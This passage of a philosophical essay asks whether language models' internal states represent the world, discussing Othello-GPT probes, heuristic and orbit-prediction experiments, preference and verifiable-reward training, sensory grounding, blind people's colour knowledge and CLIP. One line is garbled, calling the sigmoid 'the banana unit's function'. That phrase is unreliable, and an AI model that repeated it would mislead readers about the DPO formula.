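| Nonlinear probe | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Memorisation does not explain the low rate of illegal moves. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the model. On games with that opening, it still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. The untrained network is a control for the probes. A probe with an extra layer might compute the board state from traces of the moves, but then it should also have done well on the untrained network, and it did not.

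A probe can show that a network's activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations partway through the network's computation until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, say black instead of white on square E6, and then let the computation finish. If later layers used the activations as a record of the board, the network should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per case, where an error is a legal move missed or an illegal one included. The predictions from before the change, scored against the altered board, averaged 2.68 errors. The method also worked for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 before the change.

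These results come close to meeting all three teleosemantic conditions. The activations carry information about the board, and later layers use it. The untrained network lacks these states, so training produced them. Since training rewarded only predicting the next move, the best available explanation of why the states exist is that they help with that prediction. The training games also affected how the network used them. In the version trained on random games, a prediction depended almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal, while in the version trained on champions' games it also depended on many other discs, as one would expect if the network was learning strategy.

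Linear probes failed at first because the researchers had labelled the discs by colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that they succeed on the same network when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players, and the rule for trapping the opponent's discs is the same for both when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". It is also a mild case of the alien content that Coelho Mollo and Millière warn about, since the network's categories were not the disc colours. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Without labelled examples, they could link the models' states to the board with up to 99% accuracy,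 and they found that the models had learned similar features.

### Rules or shortcuts?

Other researchers doubt that such networks have a unified model of the board. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues, who found that an Othello network computes with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that each cover some of the cases. Vafa and colleagues themselves test what a trained network can easily learn next.

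In the walker test, Vafa and colleagues assign each of the five places a 0 or a 1 at random, train the network further on a few transcripts that carry these labels, and then have it label others. If the network relies on position, it should give the same label to any two transcripts that end in the same place. They repeat this with many random labellings and score the network from 0 to 1, where 0 means it has no tendency to treat such transcripts alike. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 0.48 after training on the walker and 0.27 without it. An older type called an LSTM scored 0.78. Every network's top prediction was always legal, so a network can predict legal moves perfectly while relying only weakly on position.

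Training on Othello did not improve the transformer's score, which was 0.70 with the training and 0.71 without it. Vafa and colleagues found out why by training networks to draw the whole board. The drawings often had discs in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board, in the paper's words, to calculate the legal moves. The walker example shows how this can happen. The second, third and fourth places all allow the same three moves, so a network that has to predict only the next step can reduce the walker's position to "left end, right end or neither" by the end of its computation and still predict equally well.

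This conflicts less with Li and colleagues' results than it seems to. Even their best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, an average of about one per 64-square board, so the boards it read off would often have contained a mistake. Teleosemantics also predicts the pattern, because training can only select for distinctions that affect the reward. A frog's prey detector would do badly if retrained for a different task, but it would still have had a function. Heuristics don't rule out content either, because they concern how a network arrives at a state, while content depends on what the state is for. The results do make it doubtful that the state represents the whole board. It may represent something narrower, such as the parts of the board that matter for the next move.

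### Planets without gravity

In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The positions follow from gravity, which pulls a planet towards its sun with a force proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict the force.

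The forces the model predicted were badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described them. For one sample of solar systems, it found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. Four other samples gave four different formulas, also nonsensical. When the researchers trained a second model on the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law each time.

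Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the form of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Tokens start with random vectors, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It only partly succeeded. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from its vector, the fit had an R² of 0.86, and circular orbits came out as four blurred clouds. Without a planet's distance from its sun, a network cannot compute the force between them. In smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues found that with twice as many bins, the network needed rather more than twice as much data to learn an equally good map.

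Giving the network plain numbers, with some noise added in training to make it robust, removed this obstacle. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. It still had no use for forces, because it could see a long stretch of the orbit and simply continue the curve. Liu and colleagues therefore let it see only the most recent positions. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

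2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

and the acceleration comes from gravity. A network that sees only two positions has too little to fit an ellipse, so it needs the acceleration, and under this restriction Liu and colleagues did find representations of force.

Training a network to predict therefore favours whatever the network can most easily compute from its input. That may be a hidden cause, such as a force, but it may also be the shape of a curve or a set of shortcuts. Impressive predictions alone are no evidence that a text-only model represents what its text is about. The evidence has to come from the model's internal states, separately for each domain.

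### From game boards to Canberra

Even in the best case, it is debatable whether the board lies outside the text. A program generated the 20 million random games without a physical board, and each list of moves completely determines the resulting position. A critic can say that Othello-GPT's states track only a complicated mathematical property of the transcript. The experiments do refute the idea that a network trained to predict tokens can represent only which tokens go together. But text doesn't determine facts about Canberra the way a list of moves determines an Othello board. The Australian government would still meet in Canberra however many people wrote that Sydney was the capital.

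Pre-training also rewards a model for predicting what mistaken people write. Suppose that 70% of the texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". The loss for each token, which training tries to reduce, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that follows. A model that gives the two cities 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. One that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 is much closer to the truth, but its average loss is 1.39, so training would push it back towards giving Sydney a probability of 0.3.

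A model could predict text about Australia's capital better by combining an estimate of the true capital with an estimate of how careful the writer is than by using either alone. It would then predict "Canberra" confidently in an atlas and less confidently in a chat forum. Training would have kept an internal state because it carried information about Australia, even though training never rewards truth itself. Experiments are needed to tell whether real models work this way, since a model might instead store the habits of atlases and forums separately.

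The philosopher Grindrod raises a related difficulty. A model trained on an invented language, in which no word refers to anything, would presumably also learn to produce convincing new text, so success at prediction cannot be what gives a model's states their reference. Defenders can agree, because on their view it matters why a state helps prediction. The rules made up for the invented language explain why any state helps there, whereas the streets of a real town may partly explain why a state helps predict descriptions of that town. The argument therefore works only where someone can show that the things described, and not merely the conventions for writing about them, explain why training kept the state. Coelho Mollo and Millière sensibly limit it to narrow domains, with board games as the leading example.

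### Training on people's preferences

After learning to predict text, chatbots go through post-training. Typically, people compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model's internal states world-involving functions, because developers want answers to be factually accurate as well as helpful and harmless, and accuracy depends on how the world is. States that help the model give true answers are preserved in this training, they argue, because of the information they carry.

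Direct preference optimisation, a widely used method from 2023, shows what such training does. It starts with a copy of the model whose weights stay fixed, called the reference model. For each pair of answers, the loss is

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(*w*) / π₀(*w*) ) − ln( π(*l*) / π₀(*l*) ) ] )

Here *w* is the answer the rater preferred (the winner) and *l* is the other one (the loser). π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the reference model gives it. σ is the banana unit's function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). β controls how strongly the loss responds to a departure from the reference model.

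Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the reference model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 each, and the rater prefers "Canberra". The model being trained starts out identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both log-ratios are 0, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Training then raises the probability of "Canberra" and lowers that of "Sydney". When the log-ratios reach +1 and −1, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of about 0.82 and "Sydney" about 0.11. With β set to 0.5, the expression inside σ is 0.5 × (1 − (−1)) = 1, and the loss has fallen to −ln σ(1), or 0.313.

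Now suppose the rater wrongly prefers "Sydney". The two answers swap places in the formula and nothing else changes. The loss again starts at 0.693, and it falls to 0.313 when "Sydney" reaches 0.82 and "Canberra" drops to 0.11. No term in the formula stands for Australia, for truth or for the reason behind the rater's choice.

With many raters, the result depends on how their votes are split. If 80% of them prefer "Canberra", the average loss is lowest when σ gives 0.8, which with this β means a gap of about 2.77 between the two log-ratios. If 80% prefer "Sydney", the best gap is −2.77. So the method cannot give a state the function of tracking the truth. Only the raters can do that, if they prefer true answers *because* they are true, for example because they looked them up. Preference training is like the packing sheds, where the same arithmetic served a taster in one and a clerk in the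 other. Whether a particular chatbot's raters were like the taster or the clerk depends on how its developers chose, instructed and checked them.

### Rewards that do not depend on a rater

Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a machine can check. Suppose a model writes two programs that are meant to return the larger of two numbers. One is correct, and the other always returns the first number. A computer runs both on the input (3, 5). The correct program returns 5 and earns a reward of 1, while the other returns 3 and earns 0. A common method then changes the model's weights in proportion to the difference between each reward and the average, which is 0.5 here. This makes the model more likely to write programs like the correct one and less likely to write programs like the other.

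The faulty program fails because of what happens when a computer runs it, even if every programmer who read it thought it was fine. Proofs work similarly when the reward comes from a proof checker, a program that verifies each step against fixed rules of logic. If its rules are sound, the checker rejects every attempt to prove a false theorem, even one that people widely believe.

Training favours whatever passes the tests, but people still choose the tests, and a poor choice can make the reward uninformative or misleading. If the only test input were (5, 3), both programs would return 5 and earn a reward of 1. Each reward would equal the average, so the model would learn nothing from the difference between the programs. Similarly, a checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

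Checked rewards make it easier to defend the claim that some states have functions that depend on more than people's opinions. They help mainly with states about programs and proofs, and a critic might object that these are just more strings of symbols. The method isn't limited to programs and proofs, though. Someone could ask a text-only model for the probability of rain at a weather station tomorrow and score the answer by the rain gauge. The model would have no camera or body, but its reward would depend on the weather. The distance problem would still arise, since the gauge stands between the model and the rain, but it arises for animals too.

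### Is fine-tuning too small to matter?

Grindrod objects to the argument from post-training on the grounds that fine-tuning is "a relatively marginal procedure" (quoted in Coelho Mollo and Millière). Pre-training takes far more data and computing power and gives the models most of their abilities. He argues that it would be odd if such a small final step determined whether a model's states are about the world or about nothing.

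Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that pre-training may well explain why models' output is impressive, but that even a brief stage of training can matter a great deal for the content of their representations if it introduces a new standard of success.

This answers the objection as Grindrod puts it, but a related problem remains. If a model already had a state that led it to answer "Canberra", then pre-training created that state, and fine-tuning may only have made the model more likely to act on it. Selection has to explain why a state exists or persists, and the raters' choices don't explain why a state persists if fine-tuning would have left it alone anyway. Direct preference optimisation helps the defenders a little here. Because its loss measures change from the reference model, it starts at 0.693 for *every* pair, including those where the model already favoured the true answer, so training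 works on existing states as well as adding new ones. Still, many states plausibly come through fine-tuning almost unchanged. For those states, the defenders have to rely on the more tentative argument from pre-training, or on a general function of answering accurately that extends to topics no rater ever saw.

### Facts, or beliefs about facts?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts what they represent towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and ratings, rather than towards the world.

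The Canberra example supports this. A rater rewards "Canberra" when the rater believes that Canberra is the capital. Shea's theory seems to favour the belief over the fact, as it seemed to favour the label over the banana's ripeness, because matching the raters' beliefs directly explains the reward. Where most raters prefer "Sydney", training pushes the model towards that answer.

But raters' beliefs may not differ from the facts often enough for training to favour a state that tracks those beliefs. If each rater is right about 80% of questions and the mistakes are random, the truth is the best predictor of the next rater's verdict, because it is what the verdicts have in common. Representing the raters' beliefs as well would not improve the model's predictions. It would help only where raters share mistakes, and the model might handle a few of those by storing exceptions. The objection is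 therefore strong for topics on which raters tend to make the same errors, and weak for topics on which they check their answers against good sources. It doesn't obviously apply to rewards from executed code.

The conclusion would also be less sceptical than it sounds, because people's beliefs are outside the text too. If fine-tuning gives a text-only model states that represent what people believe about Australia, then the model represents something in the world, though not Australia. That would still refute Bender and Koller's claim that a model trained on form alone cannot reach anything beyond form, at least once the training data includes ratings. The conference paper argues that a system can be competent in matters that concern the world, and can even understand them, without having states that are directed at the world.

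### Borrowed content

Luciano Floridi and colleagues argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they use content that people have already grounded. Cojocariu raises a similar objection to teleosemantics in particular. He argues that the theory became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. In his view, the models' selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters, so the models inherit a link to the world and lack a working one of their own.

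A tape recording has only borrowed content. A recording of someone saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia has content only because the speaker's words did. The recorder would store nonsense in the same way, and its construction doesn't depend on whether the speaker was right. A language model differs if training kept some of its states because they helped it give true answers, including answers that appear nowhere in its training text. Those states would then have a function of their own, although they would never have acquired it without people.

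Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that people were necessary, since intrinsic meaning in their sense can come from others, as it does when a student learns about uranium entirely from a teacher. Cojocariu could reply that the student's case is different because people evolved the capacity to learn from others, presumably in part because true testimony helped them survive. A model has no such evolutionary history, and nothing bad happens to it if its answer about uranium is false.

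How much this matters depends on whether a function has to benefit the system that has it. On Shea's account it does not, because a rat's lever-pressing can have the function of stimulating its brain even if this does the rat no good. If so, a reward that changes a model's weights is enough to give the model functions. Someone who thinks that only living things with needs of their own can have functions will side with Cojocariu, but this view would also exclude a robot that learned everything through its own cameras and arms, so it isn't an objection to text in particular.

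### Whose error is a false answer?

A model whose states have content must also be able to misrepresent. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney". *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* treats such false statements (hallucinations) as consistent with the view that language models do not represent the world at all. On that view, the answer shows what the model is committed to within a conversation. A defender of teleosemantics would call it a misrepresentation. The false answer is compatible with both views, so deciding between them requires looking at the model's training.

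A model that has only been through pre-training may not be making an error when it gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. If the prompt resembles a careless forum post, and people who write such posts often say "Sydney", then the model is doing what training rewarded. An internal state can still be wrong, because its function is different from the output's. If a state has the function of tracking capitals, and it takes the value for Sydney when the text is about Australia, then it is wrong about Australia even if the model happens to produce the right next token.

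Post-training brings what a model is trained to say closer to what is true, because raters judge the answer itself rather than its likeness to a forum post. If they rewarded accuracy, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital is wrong by the standard of its own training. The case is harder if the model says "Sydney" because its raters preferred that answer. Those who think fine-tuning makes a model's states represent its raters' beliefs will say that the model represents this belief correctly. Others can appeal to the general rule that training selected, as Millikan does for bee dances. If thousands of other training examples rewarded the true capital, the model's states have the function of tracking capitals, and the raters' mistake made one state inaccurate without changing its function. This reply works only if such mistakes are rare. If the raters had been wrong about most capitals,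 training would not have selected a general rule of accuracy, and "Sydney" would be false only by our standard.

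## Are there things that only senses or a body can teach a system to represent?

A model trained on text can easily learn about the capital of Australia, because people can write down nearly everything there is to know about it. The look of scarlet and the effort of climbing stairs are harder to learn from text. In 1690 John Locke described a blind man who studied colour words with the help of books and friends, then announced that he understood scarlet and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. *Aligning sensations* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Locke concludes that nobody can get a simple idea of this kind from a definition. Some modern theories go much further and hold that a system without senses or a body could have no concepts at all.

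### Symbols that rest on sensory categories

In Harnad's solution to the symbol grounding problem, symbols are grounded in two kinds of sensory representation. An iconic representation is a copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape that a horse projects onto the retina. It lets a system judge how alike two views are, but not what either shows, because views of horses blend into views of mules and donkeys. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from other things. The system learns these features by sorting examples and being corrected, then attaches the name "horse" to the categorical representation.

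Names learned in this way can define other names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from one sentence that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they see. A text-only model has no such names to start from. Harnad's categorical representations would also count as representations in teleosemantics, because correction keeps the features that carry information about horses. The dispute is over whether the correction has to work on sensory input.

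Harnad has not changed his mind since chatbots arrived. In *Language writ large* (2025), written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, he holds that language models have no sensorimotor grounding, which people use to connect words to their referents and to combine words into statements that can be true or false. He suggests that some of the apparent depth of the models' output comes from constraints in human language that show up at very large scale. That might explain how a model with no grounding could write so well. But some of those constraints may reflect how the world is, as when the verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events, and a model that relies on them would be using information about the world.

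### Concepts as re-enacted perception

For Harnad, "horse" is still an arbitrary name tied to a sensory category. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999) that concepts are themselves made of sensory material. He was opposing the standard view in cognitive science. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes that view as treating concepts as amodal symbols, meaning symbols that belong to no particular sense, much like words in a "language of thought".

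Barsalou proposes that a person who looks at a car, hears it and drives it stores parts of the brain activity involved in seeing the shape of the wheels, hearing the engine and feeling the pressure of the pedal. Thinking about cars later means partly re-running this activity, which he calls simulation. He extends the idea to abstract concepts. Suppose someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud, simulates the scene, looks up and finds that the simulation matches what they see. Memories of many such matches could form the basis of the concept of truth. If this is what concepts are, a text-only model lacks the sensory and bodily experience needed to form them.

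There is evidence that human concepts depend partly on the brain systems used for sensing and moving. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words. This is stronger evidence than brain scans that show motor areas responding to such words, because that response might only be a result of understanding the word. But the findings are about people, and another kind of system might represent actions differently.

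### Engagement before content

Harnad and Barsalou both assume that minds contain many representations. Enactivists start instead from how a living creature interacts with its surroundings, and the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that most of these interactions involve no content. A cat stalking a mouse adjusts to the mouse's position and speed, so its behaviour is directed at the mouse, but on their view nothing inside the cat is true or false of the mouse. They think content arises only when creatures take part in the shared practices of language users.

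If Hutto and Myin are right, the frog's signal represents neither food nor small dark things, and teleosemantics fails in the cases that made it attractive. But their view doesn't make the senses a source of content, since it holds that frogs have no content despite having eyes and bodies. It makes a body necessary only if a system must deal with the world in a simpler way, as frogs do, before it can take part in linguistic practices.

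Cojocariu defends that further claim by arguing that a child forms a stable pattern of experience from meeting cats one at a time, from its own place in the world and with something at stake, and that the word "cat" later attaches to this pattern. He thinks this order can't be reversed, so a system that starts with words never acquires the patterns they are supposed to attach to. Cojocariu agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that image input is neither necessary nor sufficient, because adding a camera to a model that trains on huge batches of data gives it pictures but not encounters like the child's.

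Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use the word "outside" differently, because the air there isn't breathable, but the model's output will still recommend stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world and not with the world itself. The example shows that the model is out of date, but a grandmother on Earth might give the same bad advice in a letter, and her words would still be about air. Cojocariu would reply that she has breathed air. His objection therefore depends on whether every concept must ultimately rest on an encounter with the world.

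### Could something think without ever sensing?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues against the thesis that anything that thinks must at some time have been able to sense. One possible exception would refute this thesis, and he proposes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental imagery. He asks the reader to imagine an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, and Chalmers relies on the principle that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

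Chalmers looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to the senses, the environment or the body. Each theory has a weak form, on which *some* thought depends on these things, and a strong form, on which *all* thought does. He finds that the evidence supports the weak forms, but only the strong forms would rule out a pure thinker.

- Barsalou's theory is plausible for the concept of red and much less so for the concept of two. Chalmers reads current research as favouring amodal representations in abstract domains such as mathematics, and notes that Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have amodal concepts.
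- Externalists hold that what someone thinks about can depend on their surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued that thinking about water requires some connection to water, but this does not suggest that thinking about two plus two requires a connection to anything.
- Arithmetic may involve mental action, such as carrying out the steps of a proof, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that it requires the capacity to move a body.

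A follower of Barsalou could object that people only seem to conceive of the arithmetical system, since they imagine it using their own concept of number, which may have come from counting things they could see. Chalmers's principle puts the burden of proof on this objector, who may not accept it. His reply about bodily action also doesn't address Hutto and Myin's claim that content requires shared practices, which a pure thinker would lack. Chalmers's argument concerns what is possible in principle. He thinks a human born with no senses would very likely never learn to think, and he does not argue that language models think.

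His account of what a pure thinker would lack is more useful here than the proof that one is possible. A pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, and could form hypotheses such as "something causes my thoughts", but it could not fully grasp red, loudness, pain or dancing. It could think about Barack Obama or water only by description, because nothing would connect it to them.

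Chalmers then gives the pure thinker the ability to send and receive text. After enough messages of the form "Obama is from Hawaii", it can think about Obama, because the name reached it through a chain of use that began partly with the man himself. It can come to think about water in the same way. Language helps only partly with red, because it can supply the connection that reference needs but not the experience of the colour. Chalmers compares this case to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly and answer questions about it, but she lacks something that she gains when she first leaves the room.

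### What people born blind know about colour

Blind people can learn about colour without seeing it. Research from 1985 found that a four-year-old blind girl called Kelli knew that colour is a property of objects that only eyes can detect. Blind adults also know that red is closer to orange than to green, as *Consensus Paper* notes. Locke was wrong to predict that a blind person told that marigolds are yellow would repeat the sentence but take "yellow" to mean the flower's texture (prediction described in Kim, 2019).

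Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested how well blind people understand colour. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) compared 20 adults blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. In the first of three experiments, which Barratt (2021) describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while practically all the sighted participants did. But the groups had similar views about which kinds of object have a consistent colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two books.

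The second experiment used objects that don't exist, so participants couldn't answer from memory. They imagined discovering an island whose people used green gems for power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers when asked whether the next object of each kind would have the same colour. In the third experiment, they explained why things have the colours they do. For objects whose colour serves a purpose, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter said that the colour makes the object easier to see. The blind participants had evidently learned a theory of colour from other people, and could apply it to new cases even when they didn't know a simple fact like the colour of a banana.

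In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. In each pair, colour helped only one object serve its purpose. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of answers put the objects in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

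| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Sighted individuals with a separate sighted group | 0.72 |
| Blind individuals with that sighted group | 0.59 |
| Sighted individuals with GPT-4 | 0.50 |
| Blind individuals with GPT-4 | 0.50 |

Blind people's estimates also correlated with a separate group's ratings of how useful colour is to each object (0.82, compared with 0.84 for sighted people). One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave more colours to the same half of the objects as people did. It explained its answer for the manual by saying that most manuals "I've seen" have a base colour and an accent. It must have picked up that phrase from people who had seen manuals.

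GPT-4 can do better than blind people on simple facts about colour. Hauptman and colleagues note that it gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, while half of the blind participants in the earlier research did not give yellow for bananas. A model trained on far more text than any person reads can learn more facts about colour than a blind adult knows, whether or not it has a theory of why things have their colours. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has such a theory.

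### How models and people rate words

Xu and colleagues looked beyond colour, using about 4,400 words that people had already rated on 18 dimensions. They had four language models rate the same words, mostly in 2023. Seven dimensions, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture, did not mention a particular sense or body part. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. Five concerned actions of the hand, foot, mouth, head or torso.

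People disagree about such questions, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. The table counts the dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
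| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Harnad or Barsalou would expect the decline from left to right. Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor motor scores: people may seldom write about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

To test what images add, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM 2. They understood GPT-4 and Gemini to be the only two of these models trained on images. They expected images to help most on dimensions that correlate with vision in people's ratings. Ease of picturing, for example, has a correlation of 0.69 with vision, while taste has a correlation of 0.01. The strength of a dimension's correlation with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

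This is weak evidence about the effect of images, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in much besides pictures, and the companies have published little about how they trained any of these models. Gemini had trained on images and still fell short of people on all six sensory dimensions, including sight. GPT-4 also improved on taste, where pictures could hardly have helped. When Xu and colleagues compared individuals, GPT-3.5's agreement with people about taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4's was 0.05 below, a larger gain than GPT-4 made on sight.

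The two research groups also disagree about how GPT-4 was trained. Xu and colleagues count it as trained on text and images, whereas Hauptman and colleagues say that their version, from about the same time, was trained only on text. If Xu and colleagues are right about both versions, GPT-4's estimates of colourfulness are not evidence of what language alone can teach. If Hauptman and colleagues are right about both, training on images cannot explain its better ratings.

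Later work suggests that much of the gap in ratings can close. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites a finding that training a model further on some of the human ratings substantially improves its ratings of other words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 newer models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, taste and movement. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76. The estimated maximum was 0.89, given how consistent people's ratings are.

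The same models did badly when Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind. No model scored above 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. They could rate words for emotion when asked, so they had the information but didn't bring it up the way people do. By contrast, Qiu (2025) concludes from other tests that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone, so the answer seems to depend heavily on the task.

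None of these tests measures whether a model knows what anything smells or feels like. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much *they* experienced a word through a sense or an action, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked about human beings instead. The ratings therefore describe people, such as how strongly they associate roses with smell. A model could get every such rating right without having any idea of the smell, and a person who loved the smell of roses might still guess other people's ratings badly.

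### Referring to red and knowing how it looks

It helps to separate three things that someone might mean by having the concept of red.

- **Referring to red.** A person or system has a word or an internal state that is about red.
- **Knowing facts about red.** Tomatoes are red, stop signs are red so that drivers notice them, and red is closer to orange than to green.
- **Knowing how red looks.** This is what Mary lacks until she leaves the room.

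Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that senses are unnecessary applies to the first. On their theory, a state in a text-only model could be about red if it met the conditions of information, use and selection. The worry that the state might instead be about what people *call* red also arose over the labels on the banana crates, and answering it would not require a camera.

The research on blind people and on models supports extending the claim to much of the second, though with gaps. The claim does not extend to the third. Neither body of research suggests that a description can teach anyone how red looks, so Locke may have been right about that and wrong about what blind people can understand. Adding a camera might not teach a model how red looks either, because knowing this seems to require having experiences, and whether any neural network has them is a separate question.

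Harnad would add the ability to recognise red things. *Consensus Paper* gives the example of someone blind from birth who cannot match a shirt to a pair of trousers by sight. Recognition requires some kind of detector, but this could be a phone app that announces the shirt's colour. The person would then recognise red without knowing how it looks. It would be odd to say that their word "red" began to refer to red only when they installed the app, because they could already ask a shop for a red shirt and complain if it sent a green one.

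Harnad could answer that this person had grounded thousands of other words through touch and hearing, and that "red" could get its meaning from those. This makes the comparison between blind people and text-only models imperfect. Blind adults have peeled bananas and leafed through books. They know from experience what it is for something to grab their attention, and they learned to talk by dealing with other people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) investigates whether touch also makes up for some of what they miss. Blind people's knowledge of colour shows that a person can learn about a property without the only sense that detects it, but not that a system could do so with no senses at all. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth.

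## Does taking in image pixels let a model refer to what the images show?

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, which gives it a partial substitute for sight that a text-only model lacks. It receives an image as a grid of numbers giving each pixel's colour. Usually an image encoder cuts this grid into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adjusts every vector based on the others, much as a language model does with tokens. None of these steps makes a vector represent a dog rather than a patch of brown pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in their blog post that a model needs the right learning history before its states can represent anything beyond the pixels.

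Models that take in images have been trained in very different ways. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) connects an image encoder to an already trained language model. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained on images and text together.

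| Model | Weights that training on images changes | What that training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | all weights of an image encoder and a text encoder | finding the caption that belongs to an image, and the image that belongs to a caption |
| Flamingo | only new layers that connect the image encoder to the language model | predicting the text that goes with an image |
| Kimi K2.5 | the image encoder, the connection and the language model | at first predicting text, later also giving correct answers about images |

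### How CLIP learns

CLIP's two encoders start with random weights and learn from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. For each batch of image-caption pairs, the encoders turn every image and every caption into a vector. CLIP then computes the similarity of every image to every caption. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1, multiplied by a scaling factor that CLIP also learns. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the scaled similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, the loss for a batch of *N* pairs is

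loss = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ) + ln( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability CLIP gives to the right caption for image *i*, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption *i*.

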